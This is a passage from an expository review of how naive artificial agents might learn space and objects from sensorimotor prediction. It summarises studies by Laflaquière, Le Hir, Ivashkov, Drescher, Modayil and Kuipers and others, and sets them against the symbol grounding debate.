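All these results measure agreement with a grid that only the experimenters can see. To test the map on a task, Laflaquière and colleagues picked three random pairs of points of view and had the agent plan the shortest route between each pair, using only short steps from one neighbour to the next. The routes it planned with the uncorrected map moved the eye along curves, while those it planned with the corrected map moved it in lines as straight as the grid and a hole in the middle of the working area allowed.

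Both maps lead to the target, so the right topology is enough to reach it, and the right distances make the route more direct. This is a limited test of using the maps, because it included only three pairs, the agent received each target as a point of view instead of having to recognise it, and the researchers supplied a standard route-finding algorithm to do the planning.

Laflaquière and colleagues think that spatial knowledge consists in the ability to predict, for example, which movements would leave the present input unchanged, and that an agent does not need an explicit map. If they are right, an agent that learns to predict its input well should learn the structure of space in the process.

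### A map as a by-product of prediction

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, tested this idea with a neural network in two parts. An encoder turns each motor state m into a short code h, normally of three numbers. A predictor takes the code of the present motor state, the code of the next one and the present sensory state, and estimates the next sensory state. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a single quantity:

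loss = average of | predicted s_t+1 − actual s_t+1 |²

The loss contains no term for how the codes should be arranged, but the researchers expected a map to form because it would help with prediction. Suppose two motor states have always given the same input. If the encoder gives them the same code, anything the network learns about one in a new scene immediately applies to the other.

The researchers used two simulated agents. One moved over a grid of cells, with four sensor readings that changed smoothly from cell to cell. Its coordinates were the square roots of two motor settings, and it had a third motor that did nothing. The other was an arm with three joints and ten distance sensors at its tip, in a room containing squares, circles and triangles. Each agent tried its motor states at random and learned from pairs of successive readings. The researchers varied when the surroundings moved,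 and ran each version ten times.

| When the surroundings moved | Prediction | Learned map |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two readings of each pair | Poor | Arbitrary |
| Never | Accurate | Right neighbours, wrong distances |
| Only between pairs | Accurate | Right neighbours and right distances |

When the surroundings moved between the two inputs in each pair, the agent's next input could not be predicted from its present one, and the network gave different codes even to motor states that put the sensors in the same place. When the surroundings never moved, the network gave such states the same code, so the grid agent's codes did not change with its third motor, which had no effect on the sensors' position.

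The agent in the unmoving world predicted accurately with a distorted map, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee accurate distances. In that world the network can memorise which input belongs to each motor state. If the room sometimes shifts, memorising is not enough, because the network has to infer where the room is from the present input before it can predict what a movement will bring into view. The same change of input now goes with different motor changes, depending on where the room is. These motor changes all produce the same displacement of the sensor, so representing them alike helps the network predict. The network thus learns the earlier rule, "one displacement, one length", without being instructed to average anything.

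The result also held when the researchers gave the arm a 16-pixel colour camera and used a code of 25 numbers instead of three. The larger code matters because it did not restrict the map to a few dimensions.

It is less clear why the map forms. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz point out that the predictor should in theory work with any arrangement of codes that loses no information, so a tidy map is not strictly necessary, and they say the mechanism still needs investigating. They also did not test how well the network predicted in unfamiliar situations, where the map was expected to help.

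*Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) stated the argument more formally and introduced separate scores for neighbourhoods and distances. The neighbourhood score gets worse when nearby positions receive distant codes. The distance score compares every distance on the map with the true one, after the experimenter has removed any affine transformation. The 2018 study had used only distance comparisons, and one of its two measures could not distinguish a map with the right neighbours from an arbitrary one. All these scores measure agreement with the experimenter's map, whereas the agent used the codes only to predict its next input.

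### Predicting codes instead of sensor readings

Predicting every sensor reading is practical with ten distance sensors. With camera images it forces a network to spend effort on background details that rarely matter for action, so many recent world models predict a compressed code of the next image instead. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained a model of this type on recorded images and actions, without rewards or labels. It has three parts:

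- an encoder, which turns an image into a code z
- a forward model, which predicts the next code from the present code and the action a
- an inverse model, which looks at two successive codes and estimates the action that came between them.

The forward and inverse models each have a loss, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two:

forward loss = average of | predicted z_t+1 − actual z_t+1 |²

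inverse loss = average of | estimated a_t − actual a_t |²

total loss = forward loss + λ × inverse loss

With the forward loss alone, the model can reach zero loss by giving every image the same code. This works because the encoder produces the codes that the forward model has to predict, so if they are all the same, the prediction is always correct. The codes then contain no information, which researchers call collapse. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network could not collapse in this way because it had to predict the sensor readings themselves.

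The inverse loss prevents complete collapse. If all codes are identical, the inverse model can do no better than predict the average action every time. It can improve on that prediction only if the codes contain some information about what the action changed.

### A flat map in 64 dimensions

Ivashkov and colleagues began with a white image of 64 by 64 pixels containing one coloured dot. Each action moved the dot by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. The code had 64 numbers, but after training, two dimensions contained almost all the variation. The researchers plotted the codes for a regular grid of dot positions along these two dimensions and got a nearly square grid, slightly deformed at the edges, where the dot had never been during training. When they set λ to zero and retrained the model, all the positions mapped to a single point.

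The model also represented actions as displacements. A given action shifted the code by about the same amount wherever the dot started, although neither loss required this. The researchers suggest that consistent shifts make the action easy to recover, since the inverse model can subtract one code from the other. The forward model could chain five predictions and stay close to the codes of the actual images.

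They then added a dot that moved at random, regardless of the actions. With one controlled dot, the code again had only two significant dimensions, and the encoder left out the random dot. In the most complicated case, the image contained two dots that moved independently, a pair that moved together and a random one. The code had six significant dimensions, matching the six numbers in the action. Encoding the random dot would only increase the total loss, because its position doesn't help the inverse model recover the action and the forward model cannot predict it.

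In another test, a triangle slid and turned. For some models, the actions controlled both movements; for others, they controlled only the sliding, and the turning was random. The researchers then trained a separate network to reconstruct the images from the codes. It produced a sharp triangle when the actions had controlled both movements, but a round blur in the right place when they had controlled only the sliding. All the models had received the same kinds of images, but the encoder did not retain the triangle's orientation when the actions didn't control it.

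This resembles the tray agent, which counted orientation as non-spatial because it couldn't turn its retina. But the criterion has changed. Poincaré's agent classes a lamp's movement as spatial if it can follow the lamp, even if it can't move it. Ivashkov and colleagues' model, which views the scene from a fixed point, leaves out the random dot, although that dot moves through the same space as the controlled one. The model learns a map of the positions its actions can move things into. The researchers warn that the encoder may still include something the actions do not control if the recorded actions happen to correlate with it.

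### Using the map to plan

Ivashkov and colleagues also tested whether the codes were useful for planning. The model received images of the current situation and the goal. A planner tried many action sequences in the forward model and selected those whose predicted final code was closest to the goal's code. The tasks were to move between two rooms, bring a two-jointed arm into a target posture, push a T-shaped block into place, and move a cube with a robot gripper in three dimensions. Each goal lay 25 steps ahead, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

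The main comparison model used the same encoder and forward model but prevented collapse with SIGReg, which pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution spread evenly over all dimensions. The two models did about equally well on the three flat tasks, but on the cube task the sensorimotor model succeeded 84% of the time and the SIGReg model 59%. Models trained with the forward loss alone did much worse than either on all four tasks. The weight λ had to be tuned separately for each task, from 0.1 for the two rooms to 30 for the T-shaped block. With a weight of 0.1, the sensorimotor model did little better on the two-jointed arm task than an agent acting at random.

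The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to recover the true positions of things from the codes, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the cube task, the better of the two types of probe scored 0.998 for the cube's position with the sensorimotor model and 0.993 with SIGReg. An experimenter could therefore locate the cube almost equally well from either model's codes, yet the models' success rates in planning differed by 25 percentage points. With the T-shaped block, the probe recovered orientation better from the SIGReg codes (0.987 versus 0.882), but the two models planned about equally well.

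In the two-room task, the model trained with the forward loss alone planned far worse than the other two, even though a probe could read the agent's position from the model's partly collapsed codes with a score of 0.991. This is probably partly because a probe can be trained to undo a complicated arrangement of codes, while this planner uses the distances between codes directly. Errors in the forward model would also lead to bad plans.

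A successful probe or similar analysis is even weaker evidence of discovery when the agent was given the answer as input. LeMaitre and Perche (2026), in *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent*, recovered the geometry of light's paths through spacetime from a trained agent's planner. But they had given the agent spacetime coordinates, so their result has little bearing on whether a naive agent could discover space.

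### Where the agent chooses to go

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's agents sampled their motor states at random, and Ivashkov and colleagues' models learned from recordings. An agent that pursues its own goals sees a less even sample of the world. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the map the agent learns. Their agent moved through a branching maze of 127 locations, one of which contained a reward, and learned to predict its next location and the chance of a reward there. While exploring, it chose the moves it expected to learn most from. At each exploratory step, it had a fixed probability of switching to a reward-seeking mode, where it headed for the reward's expected location until it found the reward.

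Agents that only explored were best at predicting the maze's transitions and had the most orderly codes. As an agent moved deeper into the maze, its codes progressed in a consistent direction, and the codes for moves towards the entrance occupied a different region from those for moves away from it. The more an agent sought reward, the less orderly its codes became.

Agents that only explored built the best maps but took a long time to reach the reward because they had no tendency to return to it. The fastest agents had about a 2.5 to 5% chance of switching to reward-seeking at each exploratory step. Agents with a much higher chance of switching acted on incomplete maps and visited too few places to correct them, and many never identified the rewarded location.

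This agent was not naive, because it received the identity of each location directly. The study therefore shows how an agent's choices affect the organisation of a map, but not how an agent could discover that places exist.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the same predictive model on the routes of thirsty mice through a real maze with this layout. Models trained on the routes of mice that spread their visits more widely developed more orderly codes, like those of the exploratory agents. The researchers did not compare these codes with recordings from the mice's brains.

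## Objects as groups of predictable transitions

An agent can use a map of positions to tell where a movement will take its sensors, but the map doesn't show which of the features it senses there belong to the same object. For example, it doesn't show that a cap and a label are parts of one bottle and that the wall behind them is not part of it. Poincaré's test doesn't separate objects either, because it compares whole sensory states.

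Laflaquière and Hemion propose that the agent look for parts of its experience that stay predictable while everything around them changes. Someone who sees the cap of a bottle can predict that looking lower will bring the label into view, whether the bottle is on a table or in a fridge. But a prediction about what is to the left of the bottle fails when the bottle moves.

### The definition and a small example

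Laflaquière and Hemion define an object as a set of sensory states together with the movements that connect them:

O = { {s_i}, {Δm_ij} } such that P(s_i, Δm_ij, s_j) ≥ α

Here Δm_ij is the movement that takes the agent from sensory state s_i to sensory state s_j. P is the proportion of scenes in which that movement, starting from s_i, led to s_j. The threshold α is a high probability whose exact value depends on how noisy the agent's signals are.

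The definition uses changes of motor state ("two steps right") rather than motor states ("position 7"), so it still applies after an object moves. This works only if the same change of motor state always moves the sensor the same distance. Laflaquière and Hemion assume that it does, and suggest that an agent for which this is not true could first learn its rigid displacements, as Terekhov and O'Regan's agent did.

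Suppose a sensor slides along a line and can recognise three patches, A, B and C. Patches A and B are on a rigid body, and C is part of the background. The agent explores four scenes. The body moves between scenes, and in the fourth it is back where it started.

| Scene | Positions of A, B, C (hidden from the agent) | A→B by +2 | A→C by +7 | B→C by +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | yes | yes | yes |
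| 2 | 5, 7, 9 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 10, 12, 9 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 2, 4, 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability | | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

After the first scene, every transition has a probability of 1, so everything the agent has seen counts as a single object. After the fourth scene, a threshold of 0.9 groups A and B into an object, joined by the movements +2 and −2, and excludes C. More scenes would usually lower the other two probabilities further, because the body would rarely return to the same spot.

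If the background contained another patch, D, then D would keep its distance from C in all four scenes. The background would then satisfy the definition just as well as the body does.

### One object on a line, three on a plane

Laflaquière and Hemion's first simulation used a row of 150 cells, each containing a whole number from 1 to 10. An object of 40 neighbouring cells with fixed numbers covered part of the row. The agent's sensor read three neighbouring cells at a time. To save computing time, the agent kept only readings in which the middle number stood out above its neighbours, and it found 27 of these in the first scene.

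The object then moved to a random position 350 times. By the end, the 27 readings had separated into two groups. Seven came from the object and formed a network of states whose transitions had held in every scene. The other twenty came from the background, which had never changed. Their transitions were a little less reliable, but only because the object sometimes covered them. By the definition, the agent had found two objects, one of which was the background. When the researchers repeated the run with a 5% chance that the background would change between scenes, the network of seven stayed the same and the background's transitions became improbable.

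The second simulation used a plane of 50 by 50 cells, a sensor of 3 by 3 cells and three square objects, each 20 cells wide. The objects could overlap as they moved, and the background again had a 5% chance of changing. After 350 changes, the agent's readings formed three strongly connected groups, one for each object, and a weakly connected group for the background. The agent memorised transitions only in the first scene and just checked them afterwards, so it could not have learned about an object that arrived later. Its groups also applied only to objects that slide, because a square that turned would have produced new readings.

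An agent can use a similar method to discover an unchanging background, although a background is not an object. In *Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018), a simulated agent turned a distance sensor in front of a wall that occasionally shifted between 15 positions. This time the researchers grouped combinations of sensory state and motor state. While the wall stays still, the agent can reach only the combinations that belong to the wall's present position, and these form a group. When the wall shifts, the agent jumps to another group without sending a command that could take it there, so it can conclude that something outside it has changed. These groups are tied to particular motor states, whereas an object's group holds from any starting position.

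### Finding two bodies in 30 million steps

In *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures as a Prerequisite for the Discovery of Objects*, Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018) let the agent keep learning throughout its exploration. They called what it found proto-objects, because keeping a fixed internal arrangement may not be the only property of objects.

Their world was a grid of 20 by 20 pixels, each with one of three values, and contained two rigid bodies between 5 and 7 pixels across. At each step, a body had a 10% chance of moving, the whole background had a 5% chance of changing at random, and bodies were sometimes absent. The agent looked through a window of 3 by 3 pixels, which jumped to a random position at each step. The bodies' pixels had the same mix of values as the background, so only a body's consistency over time distinguished it from the background.

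The agent took 30 million steps, and a program then processed the record in four stages:

1. It sorted the possible readings (3⁹, or 19,683) into 250 sensory states by similarity.
2. For each state and each of 1,024 movements, it recorded how often every other state followed.
3. It gave each pair of states a link. The strength of the link was the sum of the probabilities of all the movements that led from one state to the other at least 30% of the time.
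4. It divided the states into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, using a standard method called spectral clustering.

The program also had to find out how many groups there were. It calculated a cost for each possible number:

cost = sum over all groups of (strength of links leaving the group ÷ strength of all the group's links)

A group adds 0.1 to the cost if its links have a total strength of 10 and those leading outside the group have a strength of 1. Splitting a real body in two cuts many strong links, so the cost rises sharply once there are too many groups. The program selected the largest number of groups before this rise, which was three. Two had dense links and corresponded to the two bodies, while the third had weak links and corresponded to the background.

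After seeing one patch of a body, the agent could predict what it would see on the rest of that body, but a patch of background didn't let it predict anything with confidence. The background changed about 1.5 million times during the run (5% of 30 million), so two background patches seldom stayed the same distance apart for long.

### The run without motor data

Le Hir and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the motor commands, so the link between two states depended only on how often one followed the other, whatever the movement. The program found no number of groups at which the cost began to rise sharply, and returned two, the lowest number it could give. Neither group was dense or matched a body.

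Knowing the movement matters because "two pixels right" from a given patch of a body usually leads to the same neighbouring patch, whereas a movement of unknown size and direction could lead to almost anything in the world. Losing this information was particularly severe here because the window jumped at random. If it had moved one pixel at a time, successive readings would have overlapped, and their order alone would have contained some information about which patches were neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that this agent needed a record of its movements, but not that every agent would.

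### Changing the bodies

Further runs tested what the agent would count as an object.

| Change to the simulation | What the agent found |
|---|---|
| The two bodies move together, with a gap between them | One proto-object |
| The two bodies are identical | One proto-object |
| The bodies are smaller than the 3-by-3 window | None |
| There are up to four bodies | The right number |
| There are five or more bodies | No well-defined groups |
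| The background never changes | The background as an extra proto-object |
| The agent can turn the bodies by 90 degrees | Two proto-objects, slightly less distinct |

Some of these failures come from the set-up. Five bodies on such a small grid keep covering one another in random order, and Le Hir and colleagues expect a larger grid to accommodate more bodies. A body smaller than the window never fills it, so every reading mixes the body with some of the changing background. The researchers suggest combining several smaller windows.

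The run with turning bodies went better than the earlier work would suggest. Turning a body changes all the readings it can produce, but here the agent did the turning, so its own command connected the old readings to the new ones. If a body turned by itself, the agent would have no such command to connect them and would probably divide the body into a separate proto-object for each orientation.

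We learn more about the concept from the two runs in which two bodies counted as one. Under the ordinary concept, physical objects have boundaries, remain the same individuals over time, and exist even when nobody perceives them. The agent's proto-objects fall short in all three respects, but to different degrees.

### Boundaries

The agent merged the linked bodies because it could predict what it would see on one body from a patch of the other. The definition requires only this predictability, so the parts of an object do not have to touch.

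Young infants also rely on movement to decide what belongs together. In *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy*, infants saw an object whose middle was behind a screen. They perceived its two visible ends as connected when the ends moved together, but not when the object stood still, even though the visible parts had the same colour and aligned edges. However, the infants could not see whether there was a gap, while the agent had looked at the gap many times and found changing background there.

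Merging the bodies is still not clearly a mistake. People treat the dot and stem of an "i" as one letter. Le Hir and colleagues suggest that if many objects in our world had disconnected parts, we might see each object as a single thing. If the agent's two bodies began to move separately, the transitions between them would become unreliable and the group should split. But the agent can't represent the possibility that two separate things happen to be moving together.

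### The same one again

The merging of identical bodies is a more serious problem. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity (being exactly alike) from numerical identity (being one and the same thing). Two new copies of a book are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that our conception of a world of objects in space depends on our ability to identify a thing as the same one after a gap in observation. The agent cannot do this, so its proto-object is closer to the concept of a kind, such as "copy of this book", than to that of an individual.

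More observation would not help the agent tell the two bodies apart, because both produce the same readings and transitions. It would have to track where each one was. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, propose that infants start this way, using an object's place and trajectory to decide whether it is the same one. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) investigated whether infants expect objects to move continuously and smoothly. The simulated bodies move at random, so even an agent with a good memory would have no steady trajectory to follow. The researchers say their agent would need both a memory and a notion of its position, which are roughly what the map-learning agents acquire.

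### Out of sight

The agent's predictions depend only on its present sensory state and its next movement. Suppose it looks at a body and then moves its window onto the background. The body no longer affects its predictions, and it cannot confidently predict anything from the background patch it now sees, including which movement would take it back to the body.

The agent retains the body's pattern of transitions and can use it when it encounters the body again. But retaining the pattern is different from believing that the body continued to exist in the meantime, just as remembering a tune is different from believing that it is still playing somewhere. Meltzoff and Moore likewise distinguish representation from permanence. They hold that even young infants have representations that outlast a break in sensory contact, but treat whether the infant believes the object itself persisted as a separate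 question.

Researchers disagree about when infants acquire object permanence, partly because different methods give different answers. According to Spelke and colleagues, infants do not look for a hidden object until about five months or reach for one until about eight months, but experiments that measure how long infants look at surprising events have led to a different account of what they understand. Moore and Meltzoff (2009) compare four theories of how object permanence arises, including the theory that it is innate.

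### Drescher's synthetic items

The computer scientist Gary Drescher designed a program meant to learn, among other things, that objects continue to exist when out of view. *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (Drescher, 1980) starts from the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of infancy, in which a young infant's world contains no lasting objects, only visual, tactile and other "images" that change with the infant's actions. If an object the infant is watching moves out of view, the infant may lose interest or look back to where it first appeared. Drescher wanted a program that would also start without a concept of lasting objects and then develop one. He described a partial version in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987) and a fuller one in his book *Made-Up Minds* (1991).

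In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, Ramstad (1993) rebuilt much of the program from Drescher's published descriptions. The rebuilt program controls a simulated robot with one hand on a 7-by-7 grid. The robot has ten actions for moving its hand, shifting its gaze, grasping and letting go. It receives about 140 on/off signals and starts with no information about which signals relate to which actions.

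The program learns rules called schemas, each consisting of a context, an action and a result. It might first detect that the signal for holding something comes on more often after a grasp than after other actions. It then searches for conditions that make this result more reliable, and finds that grasping succeeds more often when something is touching the robot's fingers. The new schema is "touch at the fingers / grasp / holding something".

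Some schemas stay unreliable whatever conditions the program adds. Suppose an object moves between four places, staying in each for 200 steps on average. The schema "look at the first place and see the object" succeeds only about a quarter of the time. But if it has just succeeded, it will probably succeed if tried again soon. If the object is equally likely to move at every step, the chance that it is still there ten steps later is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%.

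When the program finds a schema that is unreliable overall but consistent from one attempt to the next, it creates a new signal, called a synthetic item. The item is on when the schema would succeed if the robot tried it. A successful attempt turns the item on, and a failed one turns it off. Certain reliable schemas can also change it. Without new evidence, the item keeps its state for as long as that state has usually lasted, then switches to "unknown".

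A synthetic item can therefore be on while the robot is looking somewhere else, which none of the proto-objects allows. It can also be wrong, because if the object moves while the robot is looking away, the item stays on until the robot looks again or enough time passes.

An item of this kind represents the success of one action, not an individual object. When the object moves from the first place to the second, one item should turn off and another turn on, but the rule for creating items doesn't identify the two as being about the same object. Ramstad interpreted a large collection of the rebuilt program's schemas as knowledge that three different objects could each appear in particular regions, but a reader has to combine the schemas to see this. Ramstad also left out most of the machinery for pursuing goals, and so did not test whether synthetic items would help the robot search for anything.

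The program may not be a good model of infants. Piaget held that infants come to perceive objects by coordinating their actions. The findings on partly hidden objects count against this, and the researchers who reported them suggested that infants may have an inherent conception of what an object is. In 1998 Meltzoff and Moore wrote that the sensorimotor theory of infancy had been "overthrown", though psychologists had not agreed on a replacement.

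### A robot that follows individuals

In *The initial development of object knowledge by a learning robot*, Modayil and Kuipers (2008) worked with a real robot that could already map a room with a laser rangefinder. Its map assumed that nothing moves. When the laser detected something in a spot the map had marked as clear, that assumption had failed, and the robot attributed the reading to an object. Modayil and Kuipers treat an object as an entity the robot hypothesises to explain such readings, whereas Laflaquière and Hemion define it as the regularity in the readings.

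The robot grouped unexplained readings within half a metre of one another and followed each group over time with what the researchers called a tracker. Because trackers follow positions, two identical bins well apart would each have their own tracker. The robot could therefore treat identical objects as separate, which Le Hir and colleagues' agent could not do.

The robot was less successful at tracking things close together. In one test, two people walked towards each other. As they met, their readings merged into one group, so the robot dropped both trackers and started a new one for the pair. When they parted, this tracker continued with the person on the right, and the robot started another for the other person. The robot also dropped a tracker whenever its object went out of view. Modayil and Kuipers compare this to an infant's lack of object permanence.

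The robot recognised an object on a later occasion by comparing shapes. It modelled ten objects, including chairs, bins and a yoga ball, on five occasions each, and the five models of each object were much more like one another than like models of any other object. But shape identifies only the kind of object, so if two identical bins left the room and one came back, the robot could not tell which it was.

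The robot also made random movements near a recycling bin for about ten minutes and learned to turn relative to the bin, approach it, back away from it and push it. In all ten trials, it then pushed the bin about two metres to a chosen spot, ending nine centimetres away on average. It never learned to rotate the bin, which slid off its bumper whenever it pushed off-centre. These results are stronger than a match between groups and bodies that only the experimenter can see, because the robot used its own representation of the bin to guide its actions.

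An agent that only waits for things to move can't distinguish an untouched bin from the rest of the room. Kraft and colleagues (2008) built a robot that grasps a potential object without first knowing what it is, and then moves it. If visual features change as expected from that motion, the robot treats them as part of the object. This lets it find the boundary of something that would never have moved by itself, although it starts with considerable knowledge of vision and of its own body.

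### Concepts as tests an agent can carry out

The learners described so far find particular things or kinds of thing. *Behavior Is Everything* (Hay, Stark and colleagues, 2018) studies more abstract concepts, such as being inside a container. The agent acted in a two-dimensional world of 20 by 37 pixels and could see only the 3-by-3 area around itself. A concept was a behaviour that ended in a signal for "yes" or "no". To test whether it was in a container, the agent could move down until it reached a surface, then check for a corner on the left and another on the right. It also learned to make the answer "yes" for some concepts, for example by climbing into a container.

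The agent could build new behaviours from ones it had already learned. On tests of whether a concept applied, agents trained in stages like this averaged 84.9% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for agents that learned each concept from scratch and 79.9% for an image-recognition network that saw the whole scene but could not act. The agents did clearly better than the network at distinguishing containers from similar shapes with holes in them, where touching the walls helps. The network compared more favourably with the agents when the difference was easy to see.

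In one task that bears directly on the problem of identical bodies, the agent had to decide whether there were one or two objects to its right. Agents that learned from scratch answered correctly 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing, because they didn't look for a second object. Agents trained in stages climbed over the first object to check what was behind it, and answered correctly 90.4% of the time. This let them distinguish one object from two similar ones without any visible difference between the two. Agents can count objects this way, but it doesn't yet let them recognise one of those objects later.

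The agent's concepts combine in the sense that one behaviour can call on another. The agent in *SNN-Based Online Learning of Concepts and Action Laws in an Open World* (2024) combines concepts more explicitly. It forms concepts of things from features that occur together, and joins concepts into ordered groups, such as a situation, an action and its result. It can also form more general concepts, such as one for all locations that share a feature. This is closer to the combining of concepts that thought requires, but the agent starts with features that are already distinct.

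Hay and colleagues' agent was not naive either. Like Harnad's category learners, it had a teacher. The researchers chose the concepts it would learn, wrote a logical definition of each, and during training rewarded the agent for each correct answer and penalized it for each wrong one. Le Hir and colleagues object that a separate reward for every concept assumes too much.

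## What is built into these agents

Researchers describe their naive agents as starting with almost no knowledge. Le Hir and colleagues, for example, say that theirs has no prior knowledge of its sensors or its environment, or of how many bodies there are and what they look like. This is true of the information the agent receives at the start, but designers can also help an agent through how its body works, the kind of world they put it in, and the calculations they do for it.

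### The agent's own equipment

The agents receive their signals already sorted into a sensory list and a motor list. Laflaquière and colleagues accept that this split may look artificial, but argue that it reflects a real difference between what the agent controls directly and what it doesn't. An agent given one unsorted list could perhaps discover which entries it controls by trying to set each one, though this would take longer. It would still need the distinction, because Poincaré's test depends on knowing whether a change happened during a command.

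An agent also needs memory, because it can't find invariants without some record of earlier scenes. Le Hir and colleagues' table of transitions has 64 million entries. A neural network stores this record in its connection strengths instead of a table.

Laflaquière and Hemion also assume that an agent has a drive to predict, while Laflaquière and colleagues suggest a drive to control sensory input, which would lead an agent to try to cancel changes. Neither drive refers to objects or space. The word "drive" overstates what is in the simulations, though. The sensors move at random or follow a programmed routine, and a program written by the researchers counts transitions or looks for compensating movements. The drives are meant to explain why a more independent agent would do these things. Without one, it would have no reason to look for invariants instead of, say, the brightest light.

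### A world that holds still

The experiments also depend on facts about the world. The agent does not know these facts, but its way of learning works only where they hold.

The most important assumption is that the world changes less often than the agent moves. When a reading changes after a movement, the agent treats the movement as the cause, which is usually wrong if the world is always changing. Laflaquière and Hemion's agent could explore each scene completely before anything moved. Le Hir and colleagues relaxed this condition. In their simulation, the chance that neither body moves and the background stays the same during a given step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. When they made the bodies move more often, the agent found it harder to pick them out, and the regularities disappear once the bodies move at every step. Laflaquière and colleagues call the slowness of the world the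 only fundamental assumption of their approach.

Objects must also be rigid. Laflaquière and Hemion claim that the concept of an object would not emerge if objects had no rigid structure, or if the agent always encountered them in the same place and surroundings. Under their definition, a cat would presumably count as several objects, or none, because the distances between its parts change. Extending the definition to flexible things would mean replacing fixed movements between sensory states with some looser relation, which would also make it easier to group things that don't belong together.

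For learning about space, Laflaquière and colleagues made the whole environment one rigid object to guarantee that the agent could compensate for the object's movements. They suggest two ways to handle several objects. The agent could look for compensable changes in only part of its sensory input, such as one region of the retina. Or it could move its own base, as people do by walking, which shifts the whole scene at once, and then cancel the shift by moving the rest of its body. The second method alone would suggest that only agents that can travel develop a notion of space, so the researchers favour a mixture of the two.

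### Help from the experimenters

Much of the remaining help saves computing time.

| What the experimenters supplied | What could replace it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's geometry | Searching for joint settings that always give the same readings | Much more exploration |
| The object's true displacement | Trying movements until the earlier reading returns | More exploration while the object keeps still |
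| The fact that a full turn returns a joint to its starting point | Noticing that the readings repeat | Little |
| A filter that keeps only high-contrast readings | Keeping every reading | More memory and computing |
| The number of groups to look for | Estimating it from the data | Errors when the scene is crowded |
| A first scene in which no objects overlap | Adding new transitions throughout exploration | More readings that could belong to several objects |
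| Commands that move the sensor equally far from any starting point | Learning rigid displacements first | A whole extra stage of learning |

The first two rows matter most. The arm simulation used a forward model, a function that converts the four joint settings into the eye's position and direction. From this function, the program calculated the Jacobian, which describes how a tiny change in each joint moves the eye. The program used the Jacobian to trace each point of view in steps of 0.001, by following the joint changes that leave the eye where it is. To find a compensating movement, it added the object's true displacement to the eye's position and searched for joint settings that would put the eye there.

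Neither calculation uses the readings from the eye's six light receptors, so the program would have drawn the same map with the eye switched off. Laflaquière and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts are unrealistic for a naive agent and that the simulation is illustrative. The simulation shows that the joint settings contain the structure of space once someone has identified the compensating movements, but not that an agent could identify them. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's prediction network is better evidence of learning, because it formed its map by predicting readings.

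One shortcut also left a hole in the middle of the map. When the eye is less than one unit from the arm's base, the loop of equivalent postures splits into two pieces. The program could follow only one, so the researchers left out these positions.

The last row of the table concerns the object experiments. Le Hir and colleagues' commands are the horizontal and vertical displacements of the window. The program treats its 1,024 movements only as labels, so it has no information that two steps right is twice as far as one. But a given label always produces the same displacement, wherever the window starts. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent had to learn which changes in its muscle signals corresponded to the same displacement. The designers gave the proto-object agents this piece of spatial structure, and the agents' objects depend on it. Neither object experiment includes a stage in which the agent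 first learns rigid displacements.

### The zero semantical commitment condition

Does any of this help amount to giving the agent meanings? The strictest standard comes from a review by Taddeo and Floridi, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Their zero semantical commitment condition has three clauses:

- (a) "no form of innatism is allowed": a solution may not presuppose semantic resources already installed in the agent.
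- (b) "no form of externalism is allowed either": nobody who already understands meanings may upload semantic resources from outside.
- (c) The agent may have its own capacities and resources, such as computational, perceptual or procedural ones, and may use algorithms, sensors and motors. None of these may itself be semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposed solutions and found that all of them failed, because each presupposed some of the meaning it was supposed to explain. They did not deny that such systems could work.

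| Proposal | Where meaning came in |
|---|---|
| Harnad's neural networks, which find invariant features | Examples and corrections, or built-in biases and feature detectors |
| Categories that group things by their use in a task | The criteria of usefulness |
| CLARION, a program that learns which actions reach a goal | The programmer's goals, rewards and punishments |
| Concepts acquired by standard machine learning | Descriptions or labelled examples chosen by a trainer |
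| Two robots that guess which object the other has named | The assumption that the robots' symbols already have meanings |
| A robot that sorts encounters by plotting distance against time | The system of coordinates and its conventions |
| Eight agents that learn words by imitating a ninth | The ninth agent's complete vocabulary |
| Kismet, a robot head that learns to ask for a green object | The trainer's pairing of the word with the object |

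Taddeo and Floridi argue that unsupervised networks still need built-in biases and feature detectors, and that a person has to check whether the structure these networks find makes sense. This objection applies more directly to naive agents than the easier objection to supervised networks, which is that a teacher tells them the right answers.

The second half of that objection is weak. Le Hir and colleagues compared the agent's groups with the true bodies to see what it had learned, but they did not feed the result back to the agent, so the comparison could not have improved its predictions. In Hay and colleagues' study of containers, by contrast, the rewards directed what the agent learned.

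The first half is harder to judge, because clause (c) allows computational resources and a learning bias looks like one. Sensors, memory and random exploration pass easily. The arm's geometry and the object's true displacement fail, because they are facts about space supplied by people who understand it. Commands that always produce the same displacement probably fail too, if a system of coordinates does. The drive to predict falls between these cases. CLARION's programmer decides which outcomes count as success. The programmer of an agent that predicts also chooses its standard of success, but the agent's next sensor reading determines whether a prediction was right, and the programmer doesn't specify that reading.

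### A robot that names its own actions

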